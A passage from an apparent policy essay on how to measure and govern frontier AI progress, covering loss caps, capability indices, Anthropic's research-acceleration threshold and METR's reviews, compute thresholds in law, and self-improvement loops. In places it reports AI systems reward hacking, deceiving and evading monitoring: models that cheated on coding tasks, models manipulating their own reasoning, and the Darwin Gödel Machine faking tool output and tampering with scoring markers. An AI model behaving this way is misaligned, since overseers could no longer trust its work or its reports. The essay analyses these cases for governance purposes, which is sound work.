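| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 | 134.3 (129.9–138.7) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 | 141.8 (139.7–143.1) |

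GPT-4o and o1 have about the same loss, yet o1 scores 15.5 points higher on Anthropic's index. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. The public index shows nearly the same gap, so the result does not depend on trusting Anthropic's version. But the two indices are closely related, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated measures.

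GPT-4.5 and o3 pose a bigger problem for anyone who wants to limit loss alone. A loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scores 12 points higher. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, a paper from February 2025, had already warned that progress beyond pretraining could make regulation more diffuse and complex, and so recommended more transparency.

The second drawback is that companies can change the measured loss. According to oaoage, Kaplan mentions the way a company organises its training and the format of the evaluation. Under a cap, a developer would want its loss to look high, the reverse of the usual incentive to inflate a benchmark score. Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. If a developer stopped a model from producing the letter Z, its perplexity would become infinite, however capable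 it was. Less obvious changes would also work. If a model with a loss of 0.76 gave a surprisal of 10 to one token in every hundred, its measured loss would be 0.99 × 0.76 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.85. The developer could then repair the fault with later training.

Kaplan's third objection is that companies that reached the cap would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. The Chinese columnist 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, supports this with Anthropic research from November 2025, in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive and to evade monitoring, including in situations they had not been trained for. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's related worry that companies could spend the time below a cap finding better ways to train, and so be ready to advance quickly once it rose.

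A defender of the cap could reply that reinforcement learning at least produces gains through written reasoning, which people can inspect. *An Alien Mind* only partly supports this. Developers increasingly have to supervise models' messages to users and other AIs, which weakens the distinction between those messages and the private reasoning that OpenAI tries not to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Whether a cap would make development safer depends on whether models' abilities that monitors can't read grow faster than their skill at misleading monitors, and neither side's loss figures can show which is growing faster.

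The objection about reinforcement learning is strongest against a limit on loss alone. Pachocki's proposal already allowed for other measurements, so the two scientists are closer than the headlines suggested. According to oaoage, Kaplan wants to track a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Kaplan also offered to share data with OpenAI and others. These quantities relate more directly to the dangers that worry both companies, but someone still has to choose how to measure each one. The companies also hold much of the evidence on the speed of research internally.

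### How a capability index is built

The notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describe the index that both Epoch AI and Anthropic use to measure overall capability. It relies on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a student's ability and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. For AI, a standard form of the model is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

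*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known results. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and *a* is 0.2, a model with a capability of 140 should score 50 percent, a model at 150 about 88 percent, and a model at 130 about 12 percent. Because every benchmark is on the same scale, the index can score a model that has been tested on only some of them, and harder benchmarks can extend the scale as older ones saturate.

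The formula uses only the difference between *C* and *D*. Its predictions would stay the same if every capability and difficulty were raised by 1,000, or if they were all doubled and *a* were halved. The zero point and the size of a point are therefore arbitrary. Epoch AI lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130.00 and GPT-5 at 150.00, both without a margin of error, which indicates that it fixed the scale at those two models. A point is then one-twentieth of the gap between them. If Epoch had set them at 0 and 100, o3 would score about 85 and GPT-4o about −6. It makes no sense to say that o3, at 149 on Anthropic's index, is 17 percent more capable than GPT-4o, at 127.

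Differences between scores are more informative, but they depend on the assumed shape of the curve and on which benchmarks are included. Scores can also change when Epoch AI recalculates them. One Epoch page lists Gemini 3 Pro at 153.06 and another at 153.99. Anthropic's version includes internal tests, so outsiders can't fully reproduce it.

Probability theory fixes the unit of pretraining loss once someone has chosen the base of the logarithm, but that unit measures prediction rather than useful ability.

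The two kinds of measure also give conflicting histories of the past four years. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, but those models score 126 and 153 on Epoch's index. Epoch finds that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best scores rose by 14 points per year, compared with 6 points per year among models without reasoning training. If progress were defined as lower loss, OpenAI would have made almost none in the period when reasoning models arrived.

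The disagreement reversed in 2026, when loss began to fall seven times as fast but capability indices showed no similar break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that the gap arises because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model could predict text much better than an earlier one but gain less from reasoning at length. METR presents the hypothesis in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research.

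Even the acceleration in loss may reflect one company's delayed work rather than a general speedup in AI research. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once.

### How much would a cap slow progress?

If companies stopped improving pretraining but continued everything else, models would still get better. Ivanov tried to estimate how quickly, using 19 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and test. They were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and range from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. For each, Ivanov measured the base model's loss and corrected for differences between tokenizers. He then used a linear equation to predict each finished model's ECI score from that loss and the model's release date.

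At a fixed loss, the expected score rose by 6.9 points a year (95 percent interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so the fixed-loss rate was 52 percent of the overall rate (95 percent interval 35 to 75). At those rates, a gain of 20 points, the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, would take about 18 months without a cap and 35 months with one.

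The equation explained 90 percent of the variation in scores, and modest changes to the method made little difference to the estimate. Restricting the data more severely, for example to one company's models, could change the estimate more, though every version's margin of error included 52 percent.

The larger uncertainty is whether the result applies to the leading closed models under a real cap. Developers used to be able to improve both pretraining and later training. If pretraining were capped, they would have a strong reason to move people and computing power to the later stages, which could then advance faster than 52 percent of the old rate. Ivanov therefore treats a halving of the rate of progress as the most a cap could achieve. But some open-weight models may have improved at fixed loss by learning from the outputs of stronger models, and that source of improvement could shrink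 if the strongest developers were also capped. Either way, the estimate is evidence that a cap would slow progress without stopping it.

### Who could keep a common test

A common limit requires a shared scale, which the industry doesn't have. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code, so a lower loss may only mean that one company's code is easier to predict. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that people can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights.

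Switching from natural to base-2 logarithms makes every slope in a loss trend 1.44 times as steep, and predictable code leaves less loss for a better model to remove. Changing the logarithm doesn't change the date of a bend or the ratio of the slopes on either side of it, so METR's "seven times faster" holds in either unit. These measures can show that one company is speeding up, but they can't support a shared limit of 0.70 for two companies, because 0.70 on OpenAI's code and 0.70 on Anthropic's could describe very different models. If each company instead promised to stay within some distance of its own last model, the companies would stop at different levels of ability.

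Private measurement also lets each company choose the text, run the test and publish the result. Under a cap, the company would benefit from a worse score. A shared test set would at least take away its choice of text.

Ivanov's study shows on a small scale what such a set would require. All the text was newer than the models' knowledge cutoffs, so no model could have seen it in training. Ivanov couldn't publish the text for copyright reasons, and anyone who reruns the collection software may get a slightly different set. A permanent keeper would have to license or write the text, keep it secret, and replace it as new models' training data caught up. The keeper could link an old set to a new one by testing the same models on both.

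Access is harder to arrange. Ivanov could calculate the probabilities because the models were free to download, but still had to leave out one that didn't fit on the available machine. The developer of a closed model could run the test itself, but it would then see the text and could train for or against it, so each set would be safe to use only once. If the keeper ran the test, it would need access to unreleased base models, which are among a company's most valuable secrets.

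*An Alien Mind* names third-party auditors, government agencies and international bodies as possible enforcers of safety standards, and any of them might keep the test. An independent evaluator such as METR has the expertise but needs the companies' permission for access. A government could require access by law, though foreign developers might not trust it with their models. The companies could set up their own body if antitrust law allowed it, but its members would be the same companies the limit applies to.

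The keeper would also decide what kinds of text to include. The mathematician's old code, a news article and a legal contract test different knowledge, and critics of OpenAI's figures have objected that newer models get more training on code. Ivanov found that web text, code and a miscellaneous mix gave similar results when each combined three datasets. Results from single datasets agreed less consistently, so a keeper who used only one would have more influence over the result.

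## Thresholds: who sets the bar and who says it has been crossed

Even with a shared measure, someone must set a threshold, choose the evidence for it, declare when a company has crossed it, and revise it if necessary. Drink-driving laws divide these four powers. Lawmakers write the limit and can later change it, an approved device supplies the evidence, and a court decides whether a driver exceeded the limit. Unlike a driver, a frontier developer often holds all four powers over the thresholds in its own safety policy.

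Any one of these powers is enough to weaken a threshold. A strict limit has little effect if the company picks a test too crude to detect a crossing, or if it can raise the limit whenever its models get close.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, proposes a similar audit for definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. The audit's questions are who wrote the definition, what they stand to gain from it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can verify the result, and who may revise it. Aguilera Briones accepts that an author's financial interest in a definition doesn't make it false, but argues that it makes the definition less fit as a public standard. The same questions apply to thresholds in company policies, laws and contracts.

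### Anthropic's staff survey

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what the company plans to do as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic (2026) describes it as a voluntary framework. One of its thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. If models do much of the work of building their successors, AI capabilities could grow faster than the company can develop safeguards or understand its own systems.

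In a risk report from February 2026, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. The argument depended on whether the model could do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of the company's automated tests of this ability, so Anthropic could no longer use them to rule out that it could do the job. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

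The evaluator METR examined this evidence, including some that Anthropic had not published. In May 2026, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The most important survey question asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so someone who put the chance at 1 percent would have had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 45 percent. Even if all 16 respondents had chosen it, the result would have been compatible with a chance of nearly 50 percent.

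Five of the 16 initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. But the company followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, so anyone who had misread the question in the other direction had no chance to correct their answer.

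One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, but the report still stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR listed this as a significant problem in its original review, then removed the criticism from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title named the safety level that the company was trying to rule in or out, and one heading was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR recommended more neutral wording, a larger sample, and an answer option such as "less than 1 percent".

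METR's most far-reaching objection was that a threshold set at full automation could miss models that speed up AI progress enormously. A model might write all the code, run every experiment and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of the research. Better evidence about full automation would not have fixed that problem.

METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but largely for reasons from outside the report. These included its own tests and months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic's conclusion was therefore probably right, but the survey it relied on could hardly have revealed a mistake.

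### What counts as twice as fast?

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the two ways to cross the threshold under the current version of the policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026. Anthropic crosses it if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI doubles the pace of progress, so that one year brings the improvement expected from two at the baseline rate.

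Anthropic compares the pace with what it would expect without significant AI help, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The policy also applies if the company expects a doubling that hasn't happened yet.

The choice of baseline can determine whether a threshold has been crossed. Suppose a model's score on a capability index rose by an average of 6 points a year before AI helped with the research, and by 8 points a year during the best stretch. If the threshold is a doubling of the rate, a new rate of 14 points a year crosses it when measured against the average but not against the best stretch. Someone also has to decide when AI began to help significantly, since progress after that date no longer belongs in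 the baseline.

Doubling researchers' productivity does not by itself double progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and some progress comes from using more computing power to train the final model. The difference became important in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic reported a survey in which staff estimated a roughly fourfold productivity gain from a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. The company estimated that the gain would have to be roughly ten times larger to double overall progress.

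Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* challenges that estimate with a simple model. Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation. If *L* is how many times faster staff work with AI, and computing power for experiments stays the same, research speeds up by a factor of *L*^0.55. Redwood also assumes that about two-thirds of AI progress comes from research and one-third from larger training runs, which gives:

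overall speed-up = (2/3) × *L*^0.55 + 1/3

If staff work four times as fast, overall progress is about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling it takes a value of *L* of about 5.3, far below the 40 or so that Anthropic's statement implies. The exponent, which represents how much research depends on labour rather than computing power, is uncertain. Redwood considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible too, and either would change the result considerably:

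| Exponent on labour | Overall speed-up if staff work 4 times as fast | Staff speed-up needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 21 times |
| 0.55 | 1.75 times | 5.3 times |
| 0.7 | 2.1 times | 3.7 times |

A true fourfold gain would already have crossed the threshold if the exponent were 0.7, but would have left Anthropic far from it if the exponent were 0.3. The same survey answer could therefore support either conclusion, and nobody has measured the exponent well.

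Redwood did not conclude that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Its best guess was that staff were really working about 1.55 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by less than 20 percent. It complained that Anthropic had published a dramatic figure without explaining what the survey asked or how seriously to take the answers.

Cotra (2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*) uses a similar formula that gives labour and computing power equal weight, and estimates that doubling the pace of progress would require staff to work 4 to 9 times faster. Sustaining that pace would require the speed-up to grow to perhaps 10 times, because researchers would use up the easier ideas sooner.

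Other evidence can make the threshold seem closer than it is. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated from this that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, though Kwa's colleagues at METR partly disagree. But in Redwood's main formula, doubling staff speed makes overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast.

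### From "not yet" to "met"

Anthropic published its next risk report on August 14, 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary from a cybersecurity blog, the company still rated the risk from automated research as low but with noticeably less confidence, in part because models had saturated its best task-based tests. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) adds that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged into its production software.

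In the public version of the report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in a private version it gave to METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private report's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

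METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. At that speed, a year of work would produce as much progress as two years at the baseline pace, minus 11 days. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models of July 15 had plausibly crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking they had not. The review agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

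Anthropic therefore had a reasonable case for its August statement. Its best estimate was below 2, which it suspected was still too high, and it was fairly confident that the speed-up in 2025 had come mainly from factors other than AI. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, wrote after METR's review that AI was speeding up the company's research but it was hard to say by how much. McCandlish agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other labs move faster.

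But METR calls this an "early warning threshold", and an early warning is most useful before anyone is sure. If a company waits until its central estimate passes 2, and its errors are as likely to be low as high, it will miss about half of the true crossings whose estimates fall near 2. Readers of the public report also could not tell whether the estimate was 1.97 or 1.3, although the two would warrant very different preparations.

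In late October Anthropic filed a prospectus with the US securities regulator. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company planned to sell shares to the public in November. Zinner compared three versions of the prospectus. On October 26 the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had already happened, and by then it was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it stated that it had met it.

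Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". In a safety document published one day earlier, it had said that Claude Mythos 5.2 probably did not meet the threshold. METR (2026) also thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. Anthropic's two statements can both be true, since one is about a single model and the other about the company's future pace.

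A company has good reason to rely on expectations, because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, and a company that waits for a clear trend will act late. But outsiders can check a forecast only if they know what it predicts. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't name the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. The company also prevented METR from sharing some of its forecasts.

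Cotra had already concluded on November 6 that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, relying on the public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate eleven-week study. Anthropic redacted most of the most informative evidence from that version. The study covers October, so it doesn't contradict the doubts about July.

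Crossing the threshold does not force Anthropic to stop. The policy describes plans to record all critical AI development activity, use AI to look for threats from staff and AI systems, conduct ambitious security research, and systematically test its models' alignment. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic will not promise to follow them alone. In the November 10 filing, the company was still "evaluating the implications" of its decision.

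METR influenced how Anthropic presented the evidence, and its criticism was public before the company changed its verdict, but it could not declare the threshold crossed on Anthropic's behalf. thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, had the authority to request an external review of the August report but did not.

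### Who can revise a company's threshold?

Anthropic can also rewrite the policy. Three versions took effect between April 29 and July 8, 2026. Anthropic publishes each version with its changes marked, but outsiders have no vote on them.

Other developers also keep this power. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal safety group reviews proposed changes and company leaders decide, overseen by a board committee. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it publicly acknowledges the change and meets other conditions. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework leaves revisions to Google too.

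A ban on revisions would leave a company stuck with its earliest and least informed thresholds. METR's objection to the full-automation test, for example, was a good reason for Anthropic to pay attention to the pace of research as well. Revisions are most dangerous when a company loosens a threshold it is about to cross. An outside body could guard against that if changes that weaken a commitment, and only those, needed its approval. None of the three companies' policies gives an outsider that role.

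### Computing power as a legal threshold

Companies cannot themselves revise the thresholds that laws set for them. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations) to train it. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and applies its strictest requirements only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

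Developers can estimate the figure before training begins. For a standard language model:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Training a model with 300 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations, which is well above the European threshold and about a quarter of the Californian one.

In Europe, the developer calculates its model's total training compute and must notify the European Commission when it reaches the threshold or knows that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as benchmark results or the number of users. It can amend the threshold, though the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block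 the change. In California, only the legislature can amend the threshold. From 2027, a state agency must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions.

Under these laws, no company can decide alone that its model doesn't count, which is an advantage over voluntary policies. The laws' weakness is that they use computing power as the measure. Computing power is an input to training, and developers can turn the same amount of it into very different levels of ability.

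Both laws count the computing power used in later training stages, but an operation in one stage may add far more ability than an operation in another. Suppose the developer of the 300-billion-parameter model adds reinforcement learning that takes a tenth as much computing power as pretraining did. The total rises from 2.7 to about 3.0 × 10²⁵, still far below California's threshold, even if the model becomes much more capable. OpenAI's o1, for example, outperformed GPT-4o largely because of later training. Many newer models also improve their answers by reasoning for longer, which uses computing power after training that neither law's figure includes.

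For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) held a public consultation on computing thresholds, which drew 45 participants. Of these, 25 called computing power an imperfect proxy for risk, and 14 warned that a fixed threshold could quickly go out of date. Supporters replied that computing power is easy to quantify and lets regulators identify models before deployment, earlier than tests of a finished model's abilities can.

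Lowering the computing threshold would catch more of the efficient but capable models, along with many harmless ones, while raising it would reduce the burden on developers but let more dangerous models through. No single figure avoids both errors when computing power and danger are only loosely related. This is a good reason to use the figure to choose which models deserve a closer look, and other evidence to decide what their developers must do. Most of the participants who discussed computing thresholds, 26 in all, wanted other kinds of threshold alongside them.

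### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

A contract can make a threshold worth billions of dollars. Under OpenAI's original agreement with Microsoft, its largest investor, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had achieved it. OpenAI could therefore gain by declaring AGI early, and Microsoft had a strong incentive to dispute the declaration. Anthropic has the opposite incentive with its safety thresholds, because declaring one crossed mostly gives the company more work.

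OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This leaves much to the board's judgment, including which jobs count and how autonomous a system must be. In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had also agreed on a financial definition, tied to a system's ability to generate about $100 billion in profit. A court could apply that definition more easily, but it measures commercial success, and a popular product could meet it while lacking many human abilities.

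In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed the process for declaring AGI. OpenAI would still make the declaration, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products, including models developed after AGI, would last until 2032. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

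This took the final decision away from a party with a financial interest in it. But the announcement did not specify who would choose the experts or what definition they would apply, and the choice of definition could determine the outcome before the panel looked at any evidence.

In April 2026 the companies amended the agreement again. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030 regardless of its technical progress, up to a total cap, so a finding of AGI no longer ends them. The amendment did not settle what AGI means, but it reduced the amount of money that depends on the definition.

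### Competing definitions of general intelligence

An expert panel would have many definitions of AGI to choose from. Aguilera Briones groups the main ones by what they count as an achievement, and applies each group to the claim that the AI systems of 2024 and 2025 were already AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many mental tasks.

| What the definition measures | Did the systems of 2024–2025 qualify? |
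|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Yes |
| Position on a scale of depth and breadth of ability | No |
| A profile of human mental abilities, as in psychological testing | No |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | No |
| Replacement of human workers | Unclear without evidence about jobs |
| Nothing, because the term is too vague to use | The definition's supporters decline to answer |

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", which belongs to the second group, placed the leading language models on its first level, "Emerging AGI". A proposal by 33 researchers belongs to the third. The researchers compared AI with a well-educated adult across a range of mental abilities, and found systems that had extensive knowledge but were very poor at storing long-term memories. The two proposals measure different things, and their accounts of what the systems could do don't conflict, so better evidence about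 the systems won't necessarily bring their verdicts together.

More evidence can still change an individual verdict. François Chollet created the ARC-AGI puzzles to measure intelligence, which he defines as efficiency in learning new skills. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24 percent of a private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that people find easy. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was scoring 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Someone then has to decide whether such a score means that the model has general intelligence or that the test needs replacing. That decision involves both the power to declare a threshold crossed and the power to revise it.

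Aguilera Briones wants public institutions to have "definitional sovereignty", the capacity to contest, certify and revise definitions that they currently import from companies and researchers. Under this proposal, a regulator could still adopt a technical definition written by a company, as long as it kept the authority to check claims against it and to change it. This addresses the objection that governments know less about AI than developers do and would write worse definitions. The framework needs further testing because Aguilera Briones selected and scored all the definitions alone.

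### What experts want from thresholds

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the survey by Schuett and colleagues in August 2025. The researchers invited 379 experts, 268 from the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 AI researchers from outside it. Of these, 166 took part between mid-September and mid-October 2024. They rated up to 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

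| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outside parties should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Thresholds should be enforceable | 1.46 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| There should be a single threshold for training compute | −0.53 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds for now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |
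| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Of the 98 statements, the experts most strongly rejected the one that describes how Anthropic sets its threshold for AI-accelerated research. They rejected control by governments alone much less strongly. They most strongly supported the statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, which is also hard to reconcile with a declaration based on unpublished forecasts.

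They agreed much less about what should happen after a company crosses a threshold. Most thought the company should disclose the crossing publicly and inform key parties, but they had no common view of what it should do next. One of the most divisive questions in the survey was whether a company should pause development after crossing a capability threshold, and 21.7 percent neither agreed nor disagreed.

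The results don't establish that thresholds are a good way to govern AI. The survey had no direct question about this, and the questions it did include may have encouraged the experts to assume it. They also answered before most of the recent evidence on AI-accelerated research existed.

Respondents who worked in the private sector, about a fifth of those who gave their occupation, agreed less strongly than the others that a company should notify an independent public body if it exceeds a capability threshold (an average rating of 0.5, compared with 1.33). They also leaned slightly against using computing thresholds to select systems for closer scrutiny (−0.17), which the other respondents supported (0.79).

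## Retention decisions: which changes are kept

Most changes to a model never come near a safety threshold. Developers keep or drop them during development, and the next version builds on those they keep. Software now makes many of these decisions by repeating the same few steps.

### The keep-or-revert loop

```
best = starting version
best_score = score(best)

repeat until the budget runs out:
    candidate = change(best)
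    new_score = score(candidate)
    if new_score > best_score:
        best = candidate            # keep
        best_score = new_score
    otherwise:
        discard candidate           # revert
```

Bhavsar argues in *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* that self-improving systems with very different names all run some version of this loop. They differ in what they change (a model's weights, its code, or text such as prompts), what does the scoring, and whether the scoring rule stays fixed. The output of `score` is the loop's only information about what its designer wanted, so whoever writes that function largely determines which changes are kept.

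In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, published a small working example called *autoresearch*. It has three main files. One contains the scoring function and stays fixed. An AI agent edits the second, which holds the code for training a small language model. A person writes the third, a page of instructions for the agent. The agent changes the training code, trains the model for exactly five minutes, and measures how well the model predicts text kept out of training. It keeps the change if the score improved and reverts it if not. One graphics chip can run about 100 experiments overnight.

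Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, reports that Karpathy left an agent running for two days, in which it tried about 700 changes and found 20 that helped. The agent worked on a model with 12 layers, but together the 20 changes also cut the training time of a larger model by 11 percent. Karpathy's notes in nanochat's *Leaderboard* record that the larger model, with 24 layers, took 1.80 hours to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, down from 2.02 hours.

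The notes also show why one run is weak evidence. Before these changes, Karpathy had trained the same 24-layer model seven times with identical settings. Its scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268, and three fell below GPT-2's 0.2565. The new version averaged 0.2690 over five runs, against 0.2571 for the old one, despite training for less time. That gap is more than twice the standard deviation of the seven earlier runs (about 0.005), so luck is unlikely to explain the gain from the combined changes, but the comparison can't show that each of the 20 changes helps.

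The five-minute limit affected what counted as an improvement. Tan's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* charts a separate run of 83 experiments, in which one of the first changes the agent kept was to halve the batch size, the amount of text a model processes between updates. Smaller batches allow more updates in five minutes. Karpathy found that doubling the batch size worked better on a 26-layer model that trained for almost three hours. The models also differed in size, so training time alone may not explain the different results. But an agent that has only five-minute scores from a small model cannot find out which settings work best for a larger one.

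A change to nanochat needs more than a good score to be kept. Contributors must show that it works across models of different sizes, and Karpathy may turn down a faster version if it makes the code bloated or obscure.

### Keeping more than the best version

A loop that keeps only its best version can get stuck because it discards changes that lower the score at first but make a much better version possible later.

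The Darwin Gödel Machine, from the company Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia, avoids this by keeping an archive of past variants, so it can build on those as well as the current best one. It is a coding agent that rewrites its own code. According to Bhavsar, it raised its score on SWE-bench, a test of software repair, from 20 to 50 percent. Its logs show that it also faked the output of tools and tampered with markers used in its scoring. Bhavsar says the result still stands because the researchers kept verification outside the loop and under human control.

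An archive makes retention less final because a poor score no longer eliminates a variant. It also adds a decision about which variants will have descendants. A rule that favours high scorers restores the scoring function's influence.

### How many changes survive by luck?

Suppose an agent tries 700 changes and none has any real effect. Each measured difference from the original is then pure noise. If the developer keeps every change that appears to help by more than two standard errors (twice the typical size of the random error), about 2.3 percent will pass:

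700 × 0.0228 ≈ 16

A developer could announce 16 improvements without having made any.

Autoresearch uses a different rule, since each candidate has to beat the best score so far. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, derive the number of useless changes that such a loop would keep. If all the versions are equally good, the second score has a 1/2 chance of being the highest so far, the third has a 1/3 chance, and so on. For *N* proposals:

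expected number kept = 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(*N* + 1)

Applying this to three of Karpathy's runs gives a rough benchmark for the number of changes the agent kept.

| Changes tried | Changes kept | Expected if none had any effect |
|---|---|---|
| 83 | 15 | 4.0 |
| 276 | 29 | 5.2 |
| about 700 | about 20 | 6.1 |

All three runs kept several times as many changes as expected by chance, which suggests that some of the improvements were real. However, the formula assumes that errors in different scores are unrelated, and it can't show which changes were kept by luck.

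The reported gain is also inflated, for the same reason that the best of 27 equally good Arena variants scores too high. If the errors are normally distributed, the reported gain after 99 useless changes averages about 2.5 standard deviations, but a fresh test of the final version would show no gain on average.

A second test on new tasks removes most of the changes that passed by luck. If the 16 false improvements have to meet the same threshold again, only 16 × 0.0228, or about 0.4, will pass on average. Some real improvements will also fail. A change whose true effect is three standard errors passes one test 84 percent of the time and both tests 71 percent of the time.

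The second test works only if its results don't feed back into the loop. If the developer sends failed candidates back for another attempt, or picks the version that does best on the second test, that test becomes part of the selection and its scores are inflated too. Stricter promotion rules can account for this reuse. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite experiments in which one such rule, REUSE, reduced the share of false promotions to zero, from as much as 20.7 percent under existing methods.

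### An evaluator outside the loop

Yang and Xu (2026), in *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, use a formal definition, taken from earlier work by Zhou and colleagues, that separates the tests a loop may use from the test that judges it. The state that a system retains after *k* rounds is:

*S*ₖ = (*Θ*ₖ, *H*ₖ, *Φ*ₖ, *D*ₖ)

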